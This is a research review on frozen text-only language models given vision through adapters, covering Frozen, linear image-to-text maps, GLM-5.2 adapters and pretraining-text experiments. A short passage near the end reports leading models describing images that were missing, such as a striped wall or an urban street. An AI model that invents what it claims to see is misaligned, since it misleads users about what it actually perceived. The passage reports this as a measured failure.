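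Frozen could also combine a picture with a fact its language model had learned from text. Given a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen named the Wright brothers. It could not have learned their name from its training captions, in which general words such as "person" had replaced proper names. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues chose such examples from several attempts. On a larger set of questions that require outside knowledge, Frozen got only 12.6 per cent right when given four examples, but this was nearly twice the 6.6 per cent of a version whose language model had 400 million parameters.

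New names were much harder. The researchers gave Frozen labelled pictures of two kinds of thing under the invented names "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name another picture. It was right 53.4 per cent of the time after one picture of each and 58.9 per cent after five, where guessing would give 50. With five new names it did no better than chance. A system would have to do much better than this to give a particular object a new name and keep track of it.

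Frozen's encoder was trained entirely through the language model, so it may just have learned to produce whatever vectors made that model write the right words. Its success therefore doesn't show that the language model already arranged things as a vision model would.

### A linear map and three encoders

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested that stronger claim by freezing the encoder as well. They trained only a linear map, which turns each picture vector into weighted sums of its numbers. For one of their encoders, the map has about 4.2 million weights (1,024 × 4,096), compared with 6 billion in the language model, GPT-J. A linear map can rotate and stretch an arrangement but can't reorganise it freely, so it should work well only if the two arrangements are already alike.

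The three encoders compared were trained with different amounts of help from language. BEIT learned to fill in hidden patches of pictures, without any words. NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, which come from WordNet. CLIP learned to match pictures with whole captions. CIDEr-D, in the third column, measures how closely a caption agrees with the captions people wrote for the same picture, giving more credit for informative words.

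| Encoder | Training | Captions, CIDEr-D | Animals named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | – | – | – | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | pictures alone | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | pictures and category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | pictures and captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

With CLIP, the linear map produced better captions on this test than the researchers' own version of MAGMA, an otherwise similar system in which training also changed the encoder and added new layers to the language model. That version scored 47.5. But CLIP had already learned from language, and BEIT is the encoder that matters for what text and pictures have in common by themselves. BEIT's captions were far better than those from random weights, yet with BEIT the language model answered fewer questions correctly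 than it did with no picture at all. (These are the scores with four examples in the prompt.)

With BEIT as the image encoder, the system usually named the wrong animal when captioning a collection of 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, but it tended to choose a similar one. On a similarity scale based on WordNet, where 1 means the same animal, the wrong animals in its captions scored 0.80 on average, about the same as with the other two encoders. The animal it most often confused with the right one shared, on average, 62 per cent of 85 listed properties, such as having claws or living in the jungle. The language model evidently got enough information to tell that an animal was small and furry, but not enough to tell a squirrel from a rabbit.

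This was probably due more to the encoder than to the language model. Probes trained on BEIT's output were usually worse at fine distinctions than probes on the other two encoders. When Merullo and colleagues kept the same language model but used a version of BEIT further trained to classify photographs, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. Learning to fill in missing patches does little to make an encoder separate two kinds of animal that look alike, whereas learning from labels does more, because people have different words for them. Text and picture vectors are therefore similar even without training on labels or captions, but only coarsely, which agrees with what Koepke and colleagues found by counting neighbours.

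A corpus baseline would help here too. A program could fit the same sort of map from pictures to static word vectors and print the nearest words. It could not write a fluent caption, but it might name animals about as well as the language model. Merullo and colleagues do not report that comparison. They do point out that fluency can mislead, because if the picture conveys only that there is a beach, the language model may still mention a sandcastle, since people on beaches often build them.

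### A 743-billion-parameter model

The language models in these experiments were small by current standards. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), from the AI hosting company Baseten, repeats the approach with a language model more than 100 times as large. This model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters and cannot take images. The encoder comes from a different model, Kimi K2.6, and has about 400 million parameters. Training changes only the adapter between them, which has 50 million parameters, or 0.007 per cent as many as the language model.

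The adapter did not start from random weights. It began as one already trained to connect the same encoder to another language model, the encoder's "original companion". To convert its output, Lee and colleagues took advantage of tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. If *s*ₜ is the vector for token *t* in the old language model and *g*ₜ is its vector in the new one, they found the table of weights *W* and the constant *c* that minimise

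Σ ‖*Ws*ₜ + *c* − *g*ₜ‖² / Σ ‖*g*ₜ‖².

A perfect conversion would score 0, and one that replaced every vector with zeros would score 1. Conversions for the Qwen3 models, which were also tested, scored between 0.77 and 0.89. The conversion therefore gave the adapter only a rough starting point, which later training had to improve.

That training had two stages. In the first, the adapter learned from 131,072 conversations about pictures, which a newer Kimi model had written. Because these conversations always gave the answer immediately, the language models afterwards often answered without reasoning first. The second stage restored the reasoning with 16,384 competition mathematics problems, each turned into a picture so that the system had to read it to know the problem. Half the reward was for a correct answer, a quarter for including some reasoning and a quarter for the right format.

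In the first stage, the Qwen3 runs made little progress for hundreds of steps and then improved abruptly. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the training error fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. The pictures were already helping before this drop, since removing them raised the error to about 4. Lee and colleagues think the adapter took this long to learn to produce output in a form that a frozen language model could use.

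### What the pictures added

Lee and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMMU-Pro and BLINK. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, which contains university-level questions with diagrams, tables and other images. BLINK tests visual skills, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. They ran each test with and without the images. They also tried Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

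| Test | Chance | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

GLM-5.2 scores 63.6 per cent on MMMU without images and 71.4 per cent with them, a gain of only 7.8 points. Without the blind control, the higher score would look like evidence of excellent vision. Many of the questions evidently test knowledge that a model can learn from text, or have wrong options that it can rule out without the image. The effect of adding images varies a lot by subject. In accounting, where the image often contains figures that the question does not repeat, the score rose from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent. In art it fell from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent,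 a difference of two questions if, as the percentages suggest, there were 30.

On MMMU-Pro, images added 14.5 points, well beyond the margin of error. BLINK is a cleaner test because GLM-5.2 scores no better than chance on it without images. There, single images added 9.2 points, but the effect varied by task. Images added 24.4 points on the relative positions of objects and 20.2 on depth. They lowered the score by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker once lighting is discounted, because the system's reasoning led it from a good guess to a wrong answer.

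With several images, GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The gain was small partly because 44.5 per cent of responses contained no usable answer, and the scoring program then picked an option at random. If those guesses were right at the chance rate, GLM-5.2 got roughly 42 per cent of the other questions right, still not far above chance. The adapter had never trained on more than one picture at a time, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge without such training, whatever the model's size. Their own results are evidence against this, since Nemotron was also trained on one picture at a time and gained 8.8 points with several images.

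Further tests with a newer model, GLM-5.3, confirmed that the improvement depends on the picture. Its MMMU-Pro score rose from 41.9 per cent without images to 62.9 per cent with them. Turning the images grey made no clear difference, so not many of the questions can depend on colour. Covering them with extreme noise lowered the score to 41.3 per cent, about the same as without images.

### Larger language models with the same encoder

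If the language model contributes a lot, a better one should perform better with the same encoder. Lee and colleagues trained adapters for four sizes of Qwen3 in the same way. The table compares the Qwen3 models' scores with GLM-5.2's.

| Language model | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, one image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 45.3% | 49.8% |
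| Qwen3, 32 billion | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.2, 743 billion | 56.8% | 50.9% |
| GLM-5.2, blind | 42.3% | 41.7% |

Among the Qwen3 models, scores without images hardly changed with size, so the rise on MMMU-Pro from 4 to 14 billion parameters comes mostly from better use of the images. The jump to GLM-5.2 is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 scores nearly as well without images as the largest Qwen3 model does with them, so much of its advantage does not come from vision. It could also write up to 131,072 tokens before answering, while the Qwen3 models were limited to 6,144. Lee and colleagues accept that this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. On BLINK, which depends more on looking and less on knowledge, GLM-5.2 did no better than Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters.

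Some of BLINK's difficulty comes from the adapter. When Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's adapter on 1,000 examples of judging which pictures look alike, its score on that task rose from 57.8 to 84.4 per cent, although the language model itself had not changed. The smaller Qwen3-32B improved about as much on most tasks. But when matching the same part of two different objects, such as the ears of two dogs, GLM-5.2 rose from 23.7 to 40.3 per cent and Qwen3-32B only from 26.6 to 28.1. Knowing what an ear is may help with this task, but the evidence is one training run per model on one small test.

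### Where the system recognises a dog

Lee and colleagues also looked inside GLM-5.2 to find out which part of the system recognises an object in an image, such as a dog. The encoder and adapter might supply only simple features, such as edges and textures, which the language model combines into a representation of a dog over many layers. Or the encoder and adapter might already represent the dog, leaving the language model only to supply the word.

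The system represents each small patch of a picture separately, so the researchers could check at every layer whether a patch was closer to "dog" or to "grass". With the logit lens, the patches showing a dog on a lawn were closer to "grass" in the early layers and became closer to "dog" only in the middle ones. That favours the first explanation. They then used Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, which accounts for the changes that later layers will make, and the same patches were closer to "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A linear probe on the adapter's output, before it entered the language model, already ranked an object patch above a background patch 96 per cent of the time, and no layer of the language model improved on this by more than 3 points.

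Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the adapter and that the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. This happens gradually. The cosine similarity between the average picture vector and the average text vector rises from 0.02 at the input, where they are almost unrelated, to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the end. The adapter's vectors are hardly closer to the nearest word in the vocabulary than random vectors are (0.059 against 0.057), so the adapter is not just inserting the word "dog" into the prompt.

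An intervention supports part of this account. Adding the direction that the lens associates with "cat" to the patches that showed a dog made "cat" more probable than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding a random direction, or the "cat" direction from the logit lens, changed the outcome in at most one trial. Adding the first lens's "cat" direction to the words of the question had no effect. The altered system still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the intervention changed the kind of animal and left most of the rest of the picture intact.

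The evidence that the image input already represents a dog when it reaches the language model is weaker than the evidence that the system uses these directions. The Jacobian lens labels a pattern by what the remaining layers will turn it into, so it could label a pattern "dog" at layer 12 even if later layers do the recognising. The probe avoids that problem, but separating an object from its background doesn't require a concept of a dog. In the three smaller Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues examined, the lens worked poorly and the intervention changed at most one answer in 12, even though those models also answered questions about the pictures correctly. The findings from GLM-5.2 may therefore not apply to such systems generally.

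### What is left for the language model

If the encoder and adapter recognise the dog, the language model still supplies all the knowledge of what follows from a dog being there. Frozen did not learn who invented the aeroplane from captions, and an adapter trained on general conversations about pictures is unlikely to contain much of the accounting knowledge that GLM-5.2 needs for its answers. In Harnad's terms, the encoder and adapter connect a limited number of patterns to things in the world, and the language model provides the much larger number of words whose meaning can come from other words. The results also fit Piantadosi and Hill's view that a text-only model can have most of a concept's role while lacking its reference.

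The adapter may also be doing no more than labelling what is in the picture. A person who knows no zoology can read the label on a cage, look up the animal in an encyclopedia and answer questions about it. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the same language model a written list of the objects in each picture, with their colours and positions. If the model answered as well from the list, the picture vectors would have added nothing beyond words. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3, a text-only model, can do quite a lot this way, answering questions about pictures from captions alone.

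The encoder's earlier training also weakens the test. Lee and colleagues do not describe that training, but the encoder comes from a model that takes both images and text, and they note that developers usually train the encoder and language model of such a system together. It had therefore very probably learned from language, and to a greater extent than CLIP. The adapter had also been trained with a language model, since it started as the one that connected this encoder to its original language model. Even the conversations used to train the adapter for the experiment came from a model that could process pictures. GLM-5.2 itself learned nothing from images, so the experiment is good evidence that a frozen text-only model can use visual information. But it does little to show that text and pictures lead separately to the same concepts, because the visual components had already been fitted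 to language.

### Which text helps

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the University of Oxford studied the language model's contribution by changing the text it learned from. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments in which they trained language models on chosen texts, added an image encoder and tested the combined models on 16 collections of questions about pictures.

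The first stage trained only an adapter, on a million captioned pictures. The second stage used 3.5 million instructions, some with pictures and some without. Han and colleagues do not say outright which weights changed in the second stage, but the language model's almost certainly did, because they expected it to learn to follow instructions then and because some of the models had started the process with random weights. The experiments therefore show which texts prepare a model well for learning from pictures, but not what it can do with pictures after training on text alone.

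The comparison covers models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, with versions of each size trained on between zero and 100 billion tokens of web text. The versions trained on no text started with random weights and serve as the baseline. Accuracy generally rose with both model size and the amount of text. Size mattered much more than the amount of text for questions that involve reading charts or printed words. On tasks such as counting and spatial judgement, the largest models gained most from more text, while the small ones soon stopped improving.

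Since every model had the same training with pictures, the improvement must come from the training on text. But that training may have helped by teaching the model English rather than anything about the visible world. A model that starts with random weights has to learn English from the instructions while learning to use pictures, and it may fail on a question because it cannot read the question.

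### Code, food and art

Comparing different kinds of text partly avoids this problem. Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, literature, food or computer code. On spatial judgement, counting and similar tasks, the best models scored above 42 per cent. Some of these had learned from text that describes many visible things, such as writing about art or food, and the others from code, mathematics or academic papers.

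Surprisingly, training on code helps a model with pictures. Another language model classified the texts by content and labelled only 3.7 per cent of the passages from the code collection as describing visible things, compared with 33.5 per cent for literature. It labelled 97.3 per cent of the code passages as containing reasoning. Whatever a model gains from code is therefore unlikely to be knowledge of what things look like.

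Mixing reasoning text with visual description gave a similar result. Accuracy improved as the share of reasoning text rose to about 75 per cent, but a small amount of visual description was enough. The table gives average accuracy when 60 per cent of the text contained reasoning.

| Share of text with visual description | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 31.9% | 32.4% | 32.7% | 32.5% | 32.4% | 31.6% |

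These differences are small. The averages for all 30 mixtures in the search ranged from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent, and the researchers used only one random starting point, so the best share could easily be 10 or 25 per cent. The early levelling-off is better supported, since it also appeared when they varied the visual text by itself. It suggests that a model soon learns what it can from sentences about the colour and shape of things, or that a picture makes most of those sentences unnecessary.

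Han and colleagues infer that text gives a model separate abilities in perception and reasoning. They measured perception with general questions about pictures and with reading charts and printed words, and reasoning with science questions and with spatial and counting tasks. Across 105 models, the two scores for each ability tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.33, while correlations between perception and reasoning scores were close to zero or slightly negative. Correlations this low do not establish two clearly separate abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. The better evidence is that the scores responded to different changes in training. Removing instructions about perception from the second stage of training lowered the perception scores most. Adding reasoning text improved the reasoning scores with each of three image encoders,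 including DINOv2 and MAE, which had learned from pictures without any language. The perception scores followed no common pattern across the encoders.

To test whether this reasoning carries over to pictures, Han and colleagues had the models explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the training text rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of sound explanations rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent, and their average length rose from 8 to 53 words. They regard this as strong evidence that reasoning transfers from text to vision. But more than 90 per cent of the explanations were still unsound, and the models may mainly have learned to write longer ones.

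They also trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The one with more reasoning text averaged 38.6 per cent on the picture questions, against 37.3 per cent for the one whose mixture they had chosen for language tasks. The gain of 1.3 percentage points is fairly small for a mixture chosen to prepare a model for vision.

### Answers without a picture

Some of these gains may have little to do with pictures. Han and colleagues did not report how each model scored without them, and a model that has learned to reason from code could just be better at eliminating wrong options. Another of their experiments gives reason to suspect this. They added an early round of training on the questions and answers with the pictures removed, which cannot teach a model how to use an image. Yet it raised the average score of the better of the two large models, measured after the normal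 training, from 38.6 to 39.6 per cent. That model gained most on questions about science and other knowledge, and got worse at reading charts and printed words, where guessing is of little use.

Han and colleagues advise against this as standard practice because it encourages models to answer as if they had a picture when they don't. Many leading models already answered this way in 2025. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked which of four things was visible in a missing image, it chose a purple and white striped wall. Claude Opus 4.1 answered a similar question by describing an urban street with buildings and trees.

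### Controls for a decisive test

A stricter experiment would start with an encoder that had learned from pictures alone, without captions, category labels or an attached language model. BEIT, DINOv2 and MAE are such encoders. Merullo and colleagues joined one to a frozen language model, but the language model was small and the encoder was not good at telling similar things apart. Han and colleagues used two better encoders, but they trained the language models further. The obvious next step is to join an encoder like DINOv2 to a frozen model the size of GLM-5.2.

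The adapter would still have to learn from captions, so it could learn which visual patterns go with which words. The experimenter should therefore leave some things out of its training, for example every picture of a lemon and every caption that mentions one. If the system could then identify a lemon, the adapter could not have memorised the match. The match would have to come from how other fruits are arranged in both the image representations and the language model's representations. This is similar to testing a probe on the cities of a country that was left out of its training.

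The language model needs its own control. A model with random weights is too easy to beat because it cannot write a sentence. A fairer control would be a model of the same size trained on the same corpus with the words of each document shuffled. It could learn which words occur together but not what anybody said with them, so it would be the corpus baseline for this experiment. The experimenter could compare the probabilities that each model gives to "yes" and "no", so that bad grammar doesn't count against the control.

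The questions must also be impossible to answer without seeing the pictures. The mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues turned into pictures meet this condition, but they mostly test reading. A better method is to ask the same question about two pictures that require opposite answers, and to give credit only when both answers are right. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. For example, the question could be whether juice from the object would curdle milk, and the pictures could show a lemon and a yellow tennis ball. The system would need the pictures to tell the objects apart, and what the language model learned from text to work out what lemon juice does to milk.
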